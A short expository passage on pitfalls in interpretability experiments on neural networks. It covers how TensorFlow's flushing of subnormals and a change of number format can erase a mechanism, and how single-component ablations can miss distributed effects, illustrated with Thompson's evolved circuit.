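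Code that intervenes on a network by inserting a value may also change the arithmetic. TensorFlow's operations flushed subnormal results to zero, so even multiplying by 1 to read out a value could have erased a subnormal. Researchers also often load a model in a more convenient number format before studying it. This is usually fine, but it would remove the mechanism from a network like Murphy's.

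Tests that change one component at a time can also miss small effects. In the top-left corner of Thompson's circuit, holding a single cell constant made too little difference for the automatic search to detect. Once the search had held all such cells constant, performance was noticeably worse, and Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to find the cells responsible. Rounding errors in a large network could behave the same way, with no single operation mattering much. To find such a dependence, an experimenter would have to change the arithmetic throughout the network first, and narrow the search only if the behaviour changed.
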